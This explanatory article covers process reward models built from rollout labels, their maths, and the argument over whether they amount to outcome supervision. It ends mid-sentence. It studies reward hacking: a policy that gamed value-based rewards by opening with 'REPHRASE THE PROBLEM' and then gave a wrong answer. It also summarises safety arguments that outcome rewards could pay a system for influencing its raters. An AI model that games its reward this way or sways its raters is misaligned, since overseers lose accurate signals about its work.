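# Process reward models trained on Monte Carlo rollouts, and whether they are outcome supervision

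## Reward models for step-by-step reasoning and the two kinds of supervision

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution, usually a language model's solution to a mathematics problem. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several solutions and to train language models to reason better. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) call PRMs a central component of both in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. Early PRMs learned mostly from steps that people had marked. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) instead computed each step's label from how often a language model, continuing from that step, reached the known correct answer. Many later PRMs have learned from such labels. The labels apply to steps but come from final answers, and researchers disagree about whether a model trained on them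 learns to judge reasoning or only to predict whether the final answer will be correct.

### Policies, steps and reward models

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released a set of 8,500 grade-school problems called GSM8K. In one of them Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, 16 people share the cookies equally, and the reader has to find how many each person gets. A solution takes three lines:

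1. Beth bakes 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies.
2. That makes 8 × 12 = 96 cookies.
3. Each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies.

Each line is a step. The language model that writes the steps is called the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system takes actions and learns from numerical rewards. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats each step as one action. The policy writes the next step from the problem and the steps so far. It picks its words partly at random, so the same problem yields different solutions on different tries. One try may go wrong at the second step by taking a dozen to be ten, and finish with 80 ÷ 16 = 5.

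On a training problem, a short program can check the final answer against the known one. New problems have no known answer, and the first use of a reward model, which takes a solution and returns a score, is to choose among solutions to them. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N solutions and the one with the highest score becomes the answer. Cobbe's team usually set N to 100 and found that selection improved accuracy about as much as making the language model 30 times larger. With a reward model of 6 billion parameters, accuracy rose until N reached about 400 and then began to fall, probably because such a wide search finds wrong solutions that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

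The other use is in reinforcement learning. The policy writes solutions, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. When answers can be checked, developers can skip the reward model and reward the policy for a correct final answer. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) credit this method with substantial gains in mathematics and code. But a single reward at the end of a long solution doesn't show which steps helped and which did harm. Working this out is called credit assignment, and it is the main reason to reward individual steps. Wang and colleagues therefore rewarded their policy after every step, rather than only at the end of the solution, as was usual.

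Reward models for reasoning come in two types. One type, the outcome reward model (ORM), learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is correct. The idea goes back to Cobbe and colleagues, who called the model a verifier. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the mark. They noted that some solutions reach the right answer by bad reasoning and are still marked correct. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and multiplied six by two to get the correct answer, 12. Trace error is the share of solutions with correct answers that contain at least one wrong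 step.

A PRM scores each step separately. The PRM in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) predicts after each line whether that line is correct. Best-of-N needs one number per solution, so Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities to estimate the probability that every step is right. Wang and colleagues took the lowest step score instead.

In training, the two types differ very little. Let $r$ be the score the model gives, between 0 and 1, and $y$ the label it should have given. For an ORM the quantity to minimise is

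$$L_{\text{ORM}} = -\big[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\big],$$

and for a PRM it is the same expression summed over the $K$ steps of the solution:

$$L_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\big].$$

The second formula does not specify where the labels $y_i$ come from. Each $y_i$ can be a mathematician's judgment of line $i$ or the success rate of solutions that continue from line $i$, and the same training code works for both.

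The ability to score partial solutions does not set a PRM apart either. Cobbe's verifier made a prediction after every token (a word or fragment of a word), and the ORM of Uesato and colleagues made one after every step. Uesato and colleagues explain that their ORM and PRM had different targets. A policy that picks the steps the ORM scores highest maximises the estimated probability of eventually reaching the correct answer, whereas one that follows the PRM, which learned from human marks, maximises the estimated probability that the steps so far are correct.

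### Value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has standard names for the chance of eventual success, and Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, set out how they apply to written reasoning. The state $s$ is the problem together with the steps written so far. The action $a$ is the next step. Write $\pi$ for the policy. Then:

- $V^{\pi}(s)$, the value of the state, is the probability that $\pi$, continuing from $s$, reaches the correct final answer.
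- $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same probability once step $a$ has joined the solution.
- $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$ is the advantage of the step, the amount by which it raises or lowers the chance of success.

$V$ is the average of $Q$ over the steps the policy might write next, weighted by their probability. A positive advantage therefore means that the step was better than the policy's average step at that point. Adding a step to the text has no random effects, so $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of the new, longer state, and the advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it.

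Suppose a policy solves the cookie problem 70 per cent of the time. This figure and the others in the table are invented but plausible.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Advantage | Is the step correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1: "4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies" | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 | Yes |
| Line 2: "8 × 12 = 96 cookies" | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.15 | Yes |
| Line 3: "96 ÷ 16 = 6 each" | 0.95 | 1.00 | +0.05 | Yes |
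| Line 2, alternative: "8 × 10 = 80 cookies" | 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.75 | No |
| Line 1, alternative: "4 × 2 = 8 cookies" | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.05 | No |
| Line 1, alternative: "16 people share the cookies" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | Yes |

The advantages of the three lines in the correct solution add up to 0.30, the final result (1) minus the starting value (0.70). The sum equals this difference for any solution, because each step's "value after" is the next step's "value before", so the intermediate terms cancel.

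Value and correctness agree in the first four rows but differ in the last two. "4 × 2 = 8 cookies" is false because Beth bakes eight dozen, but a policy that includes the dozen one line later will still finish with 6, so the value hardly drops. "16 people share the cookies" is true but makes no progress toward the answer.

Value also depends on which model writes the continuations. A stronger model might recover from "8 cookies" nearly every time and a weaker one rarely, even though the line is false in both cases.

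### Two senses of "process"

Lightman and colleagues define outcome supervision as feedback on a final result and process supervision as feedback on each intermediate step. When a solution is wrong, outcome supervision shows only that it contains a mistake, while process supervision also shows where the mistake is. In their work, people judged whether each step was correct, so the feedback came at every step and was also about the step itself. Rollout labels, which are computed from sampled continuations (rollouts), also come at every step but don't directly judge the step. The word "process" has been used for both properties, feedback that comes at every step and feedback that is about the step itself.

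One sense concerns timing. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, a theoretical study of reinforcement learning, locate the difference in the "temporal resolution" of the reward. Under process supervision the data record a reward after each action:

$$(s_1, a_1, r_1,\; s_2, a_2, r_2,\; \ldots,\; s_H, a_H, r_H).$$

Under outcome supervision, the data contain the same states and actions but only a single total reward $R$ at the end. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining step scores with answer checks, likewise describes the two kinds of reward as differing in granularity. By this definition, rollout labels are process supervision because every line of the solution gets its own number. Jia and colleagues, however, use "ORM" and "PRM" for ways of learning a reward model, not for kinds of data, because a developer can build a PRM without collecting feedback on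 steps.

In the other sense, the supervisor judges each step on its merits rather than by what followed from it. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, which was then building the research assistant Elicit, made this idea central to an argument about AI safety in an April 2022 essay. They wrote that the main alternative to judging work by how well it turns out is to ask whether it is "structurally the right thing to do". One of their examples is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected it to work because they understood the plan and the parts. The essay also imagines an AI system that advises a business. An outcome-based version learns to choose actions that look good in hindsight, judged by their returns, while a process-based version learns to choose actions that a human supervisor, with time and tools to think them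 over, considers good in advance.

Ought treated the distinction between process and outcome supervision as a spectrum. In one of its intermediate cases, an adviser imitates actions that people chose in advance, but when several look equally good, it uses an opaque predictor of long-term results to choose between them. A PRM trained on success rates is this kind of predictor, though it predicts results only to the end of the solution.

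Uesato and colleagues use "process" in this second sense when they discuss safety, contrasting supervision of a series of actions by its results with supervision of each action individually. They worry that a system could earn approval by influencing the people who rate it. They argue that rating individual actions does not reward such influence, because a later change in the raters does not affect the reward for an earlier action. But they note that even people who rate every step may be deferring to the outcomes the steps led to instead of evaluating the steps themselves. For example, a teacher might see a 6 on the last line of the cookie problem and tick all three lines without judging any of them.

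Rollout labels come from several fresh continuations of each step, not from the result of the solution under review, so they can fall sharply at the step where a solution goes wrong. In mathematics, a wrong step usually lowers the chance of a right answer, which is why Uesato and colleagues expect the two kinds of feedback to agree more closely there than in other fields. Still, neither a person nor a program has examined the step itself. The label records only whether the continuations reached the right answer, and the main doubt about the method is whether that can stand in for a judgement of the step.

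Writers use these terms inconsistently. Fan and colleagues sort PRMs by their source of supervision and list rollout labels, which they call "pseudo process labels", separately from outcome labels, but they warn that a step from which one can reach the correct answer need not be correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a PRM's score for a step, without this caveat, as the probability that the partial solution leads to a correct final answer, which is the value $V$ of the state after that step. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes recounts needing a 7,000-word exchange of comments to find out what another writer meant by the term. That writer's version required evaluating a proposed step before anyone carries it out. A rollout label could not meet that condition, because it exists only after a model has carried the solution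 through to the end.

These starting points lead to three views of rollout labels. The first is that a good step makes success more likely, which is exactly what rollouts measure. Wang and colleagues took this view when they defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. The second is that a step is right or wrong whatever comes after it, so a success rate is at best an imperfect sign of whether the step is right. This matches how Lightman and colleagues had their data labelled. The third comes from AI safety. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) holds that the reward for a step should not depend on the observed consequences of taking it, which rules out rollout labels however accurate they are.

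## How the success of sampled completions becomes a step label

All three views concern labels produced by a mechanical procedure that needs problems with known answers, a language model to write solutions, and a language model to continue them from any point. Later methods have followed *Math-Shepherd*, mostly changing how many continuations to sample and where.

### From a solution to its labels

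To collect solutions to label, the *Math-Shepherd* team first trained two language models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on the training problems of GSM8K and of MATH, a harder set drawn from high-school competitions. Each model then wrote 15 solutions to every problem. This produced up to 225,000 solutions for GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems, and about 170,000 remained after the team removed duplicates. MATH supplied about 270,000 more.

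A program then cuts each solution into steps, usually at the line breaks. Luo, Liu and colleagues observed that many steps in the *Math-Shepherd* data are not coherent units (*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, 2024). They cut their own solutions by length instead, aiming for 16 pieces each, because they suspected a PRM can learn without meaningful boundaries.

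For each step, the completer receives the problem and the solution up to and including that step, then writes N completions. *Math-Shepherd* used N = 8. Its completer was LLemma-7B, an open model for mathematics, which the team trained further on an augmented version of the original training problems. The completer had therefore already been trained on many of the problems it was given. The team recommends this because they found that a completer produces worse labels for problems missing from its training.

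Finally, a program compares the answer $a_j$ at the end of each rollout with the reference answer $a^*$. The label of the step is one of

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*), \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \max_{j}\,\mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*),$$

where $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. The soft label is the fraction of rollouts that succeed. The hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 if none does. More than two years later, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still gave these as the two common rules.

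For example, a completer might continue the false first line from the cookie problem, "4 × 2 = 8 cookies", eight times. In three rollouts, it restores the missing factor of 12 in the next line and correctly answers 6. In four, it divides 8 by 16 and answers 0.5. In the last, it multiplies by the four batches again, gets 32 cookies and answers 2. Three of the eight rollouts succeed, so the soft label is 3/8 = 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

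Training uses the PRM loss given earlier, with these labels as the $y_i$. Suppose the PRM gives the false line a score of 0.9. Under the hard label, the loss for that line is $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.11$, and training pushes the score up towards 1. Under the soft label, which comes from the same eight rollouts, the loss is $-(0.375\log 0.9 + 0.625\log 0.1) \approx 1.48$, and training pushes the score down towards 0.375.

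*Math-Shepherd* trained on hard labels for convenience. With only two labels, the team could use an ordinary language-model training program and have the model predict one of two marker words, meaning "has potential" and "no potential". *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), by a separate team, developed the same method at the same time but trained on soft labels. It used one model, Google's PaLM 2, both to write the solutions and to complete them.

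The completer only continues the text, and nobody judges the individual steps. When the completer corrects a mistake, as in three of the rollouts above, it raises the label of the incorrect step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows a real solution with an obvious error at its sixth step, from which a completer still reached the correct answer.

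### What the labels estimate

Write $\mu$ for the completer and $p$ for the probability that one rollout from a given step reaches the correct answer. By the definitions of the previous section, $p$ is the completer's Q-value for the step, $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$. The rollouts are independent, so the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, the same one that governs the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. For the soft label this gives

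$$\mathbb{E}[y^{\text{soft}}] = p = Q^{\mu}(s,a), \qquad \text{Var}(y^{\text{soft}}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N},$$

as Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, a study of PRMs for problems with images. The soft label is an unbiased estimate of the Q-value: over many repetitions of the eight rollouts, it would average exactly $p$.

A single label can still be far off. Eight rollouts allow only nine labels, from 0/8 to 8/8. The noise is largest when $p$ is near the middle of its range, as Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection*. At $p = 0.5$ the standard deviation is 0.18. If three of the eight rollouts succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for $p$ runs from about 0.09 to 0.76.

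More rollouts would reduce this noise, but the label would still estimate the Q-value of the model that generated them. *Math-Shepherd* used LLemma-7B to generate its labels, then used PRMs trained on those labels to score solutions by models of up to 70 billion parameters. Those models may have had a quite different chance of correctly finishing the same partial solution.

The label also reflects the value after a step, not how much the step changed that value. "16 people share the cookies" had an advantage of zero in the earlier table, but the value after it was 0.70, so its soft label would average 0.70 too. Subtracting the previous state's label from the new state's would estimate the advantage, but with more noise. With eight rollouts from each state and $p$ near 0.7, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.23, which is larger than the magnitude of most advantages in that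 table.

The hard label estimates something else. It is 0 only if all N rollouts fail, which happens with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[y^{\text{hard}}] = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

The table gives the chance that a step receives the hard label 1.

| Completer's chance of success, p | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
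| 0.10 | 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 76% | 94% | over 99% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

With *Math-Shepherd*'s eight rollouts, a step from which the completer succeeds one time in twenty has a 34 per cent chance of counting as good. If the completer succeeds three times in ten, the chance is 94 per cent. Extra rollouts make a soft label more precise, but they also make a hard label of 1 more likely, and with enough of them any step that leaves the completer some chance of success gets a 1. Hard labels from data sets with different numbers of rollouts therefore don't mean the same thing. Li and colleagues used a public set of 3.17 million steps, each with 16 rollouts, in which only 3.6 per cent had the hard label 0.

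The expected hard label rises with $p$. A PRM that learned it perfectly would rank steps in the same order as one that learned the soft label, but its scores would cluster near 1. For N = 8, a score of 0.9 from such a PRM corresponds to a success rate of only 0.25.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether hard or soft labels train a better PRM. *Math-Shepherd* reports no substantial difference when the PRMs were used to choose among solutions. Luo and colleagues found that a PRM trained on soft labels classified individual steps with 70.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 63.3 per cent for one trained on hard labels. Li and colleagues found that hard labels did better by about three and a half points on a benchmark with human step labels, for both of the models they trained. They suggest that a PRM trained on soft labels partly learns the sampling noise. Their results got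 worse when a step needed two or three successful completions, instead of one, to be labelled 1. These experiments used different models, problems and tests, so it remains unclear which kind of label is better.

Sun, Du and colleagues replaced the "at least one" rule with a relative one. They count a step as correct if the completer's success rate from that step is more than half its success rate from the bare problem. They chose one half after comparing the ratio with human labels for 1,000 steps, so their method did use human judgements of steps, but only to set the threshold.

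### One rollout per step and the outcome reward model

An ORM can learn the same quantity without extra rollouts. Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM by labeling every step with the final result of its solution. The policy wrote the steps after step $i$ by sampling a continuation from that point, so they are one rollout from step $i$ with the policy as the completer. The ORM's label is therefore the rollout label for N = 1, where soft and hard labels coincide, and its expectation is $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$.

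A label of 0 or 1 looks like a poor estimate of a probability, but training averages over many solutions. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, proved that a model trained this way learns the value of each partial solution. Their argument works as follows. Suppose that 60 sampled solutions to the cookie problem open with the same first line and that 48 of them reach the correct answer. The model must give that line one score $f$, and the total squared error over the 60 solutions is

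$$48(f-1)^2 + 12f^2.$$

The derivative, $96(f-1) + 24f$, is zero at $f = 0.8$, the success rate of solutions that start with this line. Cross-entropy has its minimum at the same point. Yu and colleagues liken this to Monte Carlo estimation, which estimates an average from random samples and gives the rollout method its name. Cobbe and colleagues had already remarked in 2021 that their verifier could be seen as a value function.

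The proof applies to an outcome reward model (ORM) that fits its training data as well as possible, and even that model's estimates are only as accurate as the sample allows. Few solutions share their first six lines, though many may share the first, so later in a solution the ORM has to generalise from partial solutions that are similar but not identical.

Fresh rollouts help most with failed solutions. In the one that takes a dozen to be ten, the first line is sound and the second is not. Assume that the completer's chances match the values in the earlier table:

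| Line of the failed solution | ORM label | Average soft label | Chance of hard label 1 (N = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies" | 0 | 0.80 | over 99% |
| "8 × 10 = 80 cookies" | 0 | 0.05 | 34% |
| "80 ÷ 16 = 5 each" | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The ORM's labels are the same on all three lines because the lines share a single rollout. The ORM can learn that the first line was a good start only from other solutions in which the same line led to 6. Rollout labels show the drop within this one solution. Nothing remains to complete after the last line, so every method labels that line with the solution's own result.

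The practical benefit of extra rollouts is less clear. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) sampled 32 solutions per problem and varied the number of rollouts per step. With one rollout, taken from the solution itself, best-of-15 selection reached 85.3 per cent on GSM8K and 34.2 per cent on MATH, and building the training data took 8.5 hours on A100 chips. More rollouts changed accuracy by only about one percentage point, while computing time grew substantially. Xu and colleagues think the variety of 32 solutions makes up for the noise in each label. However, their test measured how often the PRM picked a solution with the right final answer, which a PRM can do well without locating errors.

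Xu and colleagues call their model a PRM, but Uesato and colleagues would have called a model trained on these labels an ORM. *FreePRM* (2025) also derives "pseudo" step labels from the final result. Because these labels are noisy, it lets the model assign some probability to a third option besides correct and incorrect, for steps whose correctness can't be determined from the final answer. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) uses a model that gives each step separate scores for whether the step is correct (the "reward") and for the chance of eventual success (the "value"). The paper treats soft labels, hard labels and copied final results as ways to estimate only the value.

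A PRM trained on stored rollout labels still differs from a value function in reinforcement learning in how it is trained. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an ORM learns from a fixed set of labels, whereas a value function learns from the current policy's output during training. The PRM is like an ORM in this respect, so it predicts the success of the completer that produced its labels, even after the policy has changed.

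### The cost of labelling and the search for the first error

Labelling every step takes far more computation than writing the solutions. In the PaLM 2 experiments of *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, solutions averaged 4.5 steps on GSM8K and 11 on MATH. If the *Math-Shepherd* solutions were about as long, eight rollouts per step would come to roughly 6 million rollouts for GSM8K and 24 million for MATH. Rollouts from later steps are shorter, but if every completed solution has 11 steps, labelling an 11-step solution still means writing 8 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 440 further steps, 40 times as many as in the solution. *Math-Shepherd* names the cost of this computation as a limitation, but judges it much lower than the cost of human labels.

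Luo and colleagues reduced it with a method called OmegaPRM. They relied on a suggestion by Lightman and colleagues that a PRM needs labels only up to the first mistake. In a solution with a wrong final answer, a binary search can find that mistake by testing the middle and discarding half of the solution each time. Suppose that a solution has 16 steps and first goes wrong at step 11:

1. The completer continues from step 8. Some of the eight rollouts succeed, so the search moves to steps 9 to 16.
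2. It continues from step 12. None succeeds, which leaves steps 9 to 12.
3. It continues from step 10. Some succeed, which leaves steps 11 and 12.
4. It continues from step 11. None succeeds, so step 11 is the first bad step.

The search runs four tests of eight rollouts each, for a total of 32. Testing all 16 steps would take 128, so the search saves three quarters of the rollouts. The saving grows with the length of the solution, because doubling the number of steps adds only one test. A 64-step solution needs 48 rollouts instead of 512.

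The drawback of this search is that most steps get their labels by inference. Sun, Du and colleagues describe the usual convention, which counts every step before the first error as correct and every step after it as incorrect. In the example, the completer tested only four of the sixteen steps. The search also relies on every test being right. If the completer had a 5 per cent chance of success from step 12, then by the formula for hard labels at least one of eight rollouts would succeed 34 per cent of the time. The search would then move on to steps 13 to 16 and never return, so steps 11 and 12 would count as correct.

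The completer can recover from a wrong step on a very easy problem and fail from a correct step on a very hard one. To limit the resulting labeling errors, Luo and colleagues first ran 32 rollouts from each problem statement alone and dropped the problems on which all or none succeeded.

OmegaPRM also reuses its rollouts by storing them in a tree whose branches are different continuations of the same partial solution. A rollout that ends in a wrong answer can become the next solution to search. The method prioritises wrong rollouts from points where most others succeeded, since these contain mistakes that the model could have avoided. With the same computation, Luo and colleagues obtained 15 million labels, 75 times the 200,000 obtained by testing every step. Binary search saves only a factor of four on a 16-step solution, so much of the gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts.

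Sun, Du and colleagues refined the search after finding that models tend to make their first mistake earlier on harder problems. They start the search before the midpoint on hard problems and after it on easy ones, and adjust the number of rollouts to the difficulty. They report that this cut the computation needed for labelling by 64 per cent compared with checking the steps in order.

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) labels most or all steps without rollouts. It computes how much a step raises the probability that a language model assigns to the correct answer, and subtracts the average rise for several wrong answers. This took 84 per cent less time than labelling with eight rollouts and generated 98 per cent fewer tokens. But like OmegaPRM, the method still needs the correct answer. Luo and colleagues list this requirement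 as a limitation of OmegaPRM because it rules out open-ended tasks that have no reference answer.

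## The view that a good step is one that makes success more likely

Wang and colleagues defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They argued that reasoning is a procedure for reaching a well-founded result, so a step that can lead to such a result is a good one. They took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, in which game-playing programs judge a position by playing on from it many times and counting the wins. Wang and colleagues accepted that the definition introduces some noise, as marking whole solutions by their answers also does.

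Yu and colleagues make a similar case for search. They argue that a program choosing which of several unfinished solutions to continue should judge each by the answer it might reach, rather than by whether its lines so far are correct. One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 4, 10 and 10, a player can begin with 10 × 10 = 100 and finish with (100 − 4) ÷ 4 = 24. Beginning with 10 + 10 = 20 is also correct arithmetic, but no combination of 20, 4 and 4 makes 24. A check for errors would pass both openings, so only an estimate of the chance of success would favour the first. With a value model guiding the search, a 7-billion-parameter language model solved 78.7 per cent of the games. It solved 11 per cent when it wrote a single solution, and 11.7 per cent when it wrote 100 and took the most common answer.

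### Math-Shepherd's results

To test its PRM, *Math-Shepherd* had language models write 256 solutions to each problem. It compared three ways of choosing the final answer: an ORM, the PRM, and majority voting, which takes the most common answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on 500 problems from MATH.

| Model writing the solutions | Test | Majority voting | ORM | PRM |
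|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| LLemma-34B | GSM8K | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| LLaMA2-70B | MATH | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| LLemma-34B | MATH | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-67B | MATH | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |

The PRM did best in all six rows. Its lead over the ORM was larger on MATH, where solutions take more steps, but the smallest lead there was 1.7 points, which is only eight or nine problems. The PRM also used data more efficiently. With 10,000 training examples, it was about 4 points more accurate than the ORM. Reward model size also mattered, since a small reward model choosing among a much larger model's solutions did worse than majority voting.

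For reinforcement learning, the team used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with a reward after every step. This raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent on MATH. PPO with an ORM's reward only at the end of each solution reached 81.8 and 31.3 per cent, which was more than half of the gain on each benchmark. The PRM was then worse than majority voting at choosing among the step-by-step-trained model's MATH solutions (41.1 against 42.3 per cent). Wang and colleagues think the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model.

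On MATH, the PRM trained on rollout labels was better at choosing solutions than a PRM trained on PRM800K, the human step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues. *Math-Shepherd* notes that its data set was four times as large, and that PRM800K labels solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those of the open models in the test. It does not conclude that rollouts are a better way to judge steps than human labeling, and it leaves the effect of noise in its own labels undetermined.

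These results are from 2023, and the models were weak by present standards. The results all measure final answers and support the claim that rollout labels help find correct answers, which is all the definition requires.

### Progress instead of value

Setlur and colleagues kept the aim but argued that the reward for a step should measure progress, by which they mean the step's advantage. They noted that by 2024, PRMs with automatic labels had beaten ORMs in reinforcement learning by only 1 to 2 per cent, which raised doubts about whether PRMs were worth having. They argued against rewarding correctness, because a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to the answer, and rewards should not discourage steps that help. They also rejected value, which *Math-Shepherd*'s labels reflect.

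Their first example concerns beam search, which keeps a fixed number of unfinished solutions, samples several next steps for each, and again keeps only the best. Suppose it keeps two, a promising one (A) and a poor one (B). One step from A lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and one step from B raises it by 0.20. The other values in the table are invented, and the table assumes that each solution has three equally likely next steps.

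| Step | Value before | Value after | Advantage | Value after + half the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.525 |
| A2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.15 | 0.825 |
| A3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| B1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.60 |
| B2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| B3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.15 |

A search by value keeps A2 and A1 and abandons B, although A1 did harm and B1 helped more than any other step. Adding half the advantage to the value makes the search keep A2 and B1 instead. A weight of one half worked best for two of the three models in the study.

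A1 still has a better chance of success than B1, so a program that could continue only one of them should choose A1. The argument for B1 is that A1 and A2 share a beginning, so keeping both of those limits the search to that beginning early on. Setlur and colleagues want the search to include different approaches while it is unclear which will work. They grant that the problem does not arise on every question, and that it disappears if the program can keep every unfinished solution.

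In reinforcement learning, rewarding value has a worse effect. In the cookie problem, the line "16 people share the cookies" had a value of 0.70 and an advantage of zero. If the reward is the sum of the values after each line, the policy can get another 0.70 each time it repeats this line. Ten such lines followed by the wrong solution (8 dozen, 80 cookies, 5 each) would score 7.00 + 0.80 + 0.05 + 0 = 7.85, while the correct three-line solution would score 0.80 + 0.95 + 1.00 = 2.75. If the reward is the sum of the advantages, the repeated lines add nothing, the wrong solution scores −0.70 and the correct one scores 0.30.

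Setlur and colleagues saw a real policy fail in a similar way. When they added a strong model's values to its reward, the policy learned to begin its solutions with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". The strong model was as likely to succeed after this line as before it, so the line earned a high reward. One problem asked for $x^2+y^2-z^2+2xy$ at $x=-3$, $y=5$ and $z=-4$. The policy restated the question, wrote that one only needs to plug in the numbers, and answered −2 instead of the correct −12.

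A theoretical result supports using the advantage. Jia and colleagues proved that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward, whereas Q-values can lead to a worse policy. For written solutions, the advantage works because the advantages of the steps add up to the final result minus the starting value. The policy in training cannot change the starting value, so it can raise the total only by getting more answers right.

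### The choice of prover

An advantage depends on whose chance of success it measures. The obvious candidate is the policy in training, but Setlur and colleagues show that its own advantages add nothing to training on final answers. They measure progress with a different policy, which they call the prover. Their reward for a step is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy they want to improve (the base policy), $\mu$ is the prover and $\alpha$ is the weight on progress.

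A very strong prover is no use because it can finish the problem from almost any point in the solution. Its chance of success stays close to 1 after every step, even a bad one, so the advantages are all near zero. They are also near zero for a very weak prover, which fails from almost any point. The prover has to be strong enough to succeed after a helpful step but weak enough to fail after an unhelpful one.

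One way to adjust a prover's strength is to give a model K attempts and count a success if any of them reaches the correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of the K attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. This is also the formula for the expected hard label, so *Math-Shepherd*'s hard labels in effect estimated the value of a prover with eight attempts. The table shows how much progress a step makes under provers with different K.

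| Effect of the step on one attempt's chance | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.01 to 0.02 | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.20 |
| From 0.10 to 0.30 | +0.20 | +0.42 | +0.03 |
| From 0.80 to 0.95 | +0.15 | under +0.01 | under +0.01 |

When success is rare, a difference that would barely show in one attempt becomes clear with 32, but even four attempts hide it when success is common. The best prover therefore depends on how hard the problem is for the model, and changes as the model improves.

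Setlur and colleagues express the two requirements for a prover in a theorem. With a small learning rate $\gamma$ and exact knowledge of the advantages, a single update raises the policy's average chance of success by at least an amount proportional to

$$\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^{\mu}(s,a)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^{\mu}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

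The variance is large when the prover distinguishes sharply between the steps the policy might take. The other term is positive when the prover and policy agree on which steps are good and negative when they disagree. Neither term requires the prover to be better than the policy at solving problems, so a weak model can help improve a stronger one.

The experiments on Google's Gemma 2 models were consistent with this. In beam search with the 2-billion-parameter model, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32. The 27-billion model did better with the 9-billion model as its prover than when it served as its own prover. In reinforcement learning, the 2-billion model was the best prover for both policies the team trained, including the 9-billion one.

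### Training a process advantage verifier

Sampling from the prover at every step of a search would be slow, so Setlur and colleagues trained a model to predict its advantages. They call this model a process advantage verifier (PAV), and build it as follows:

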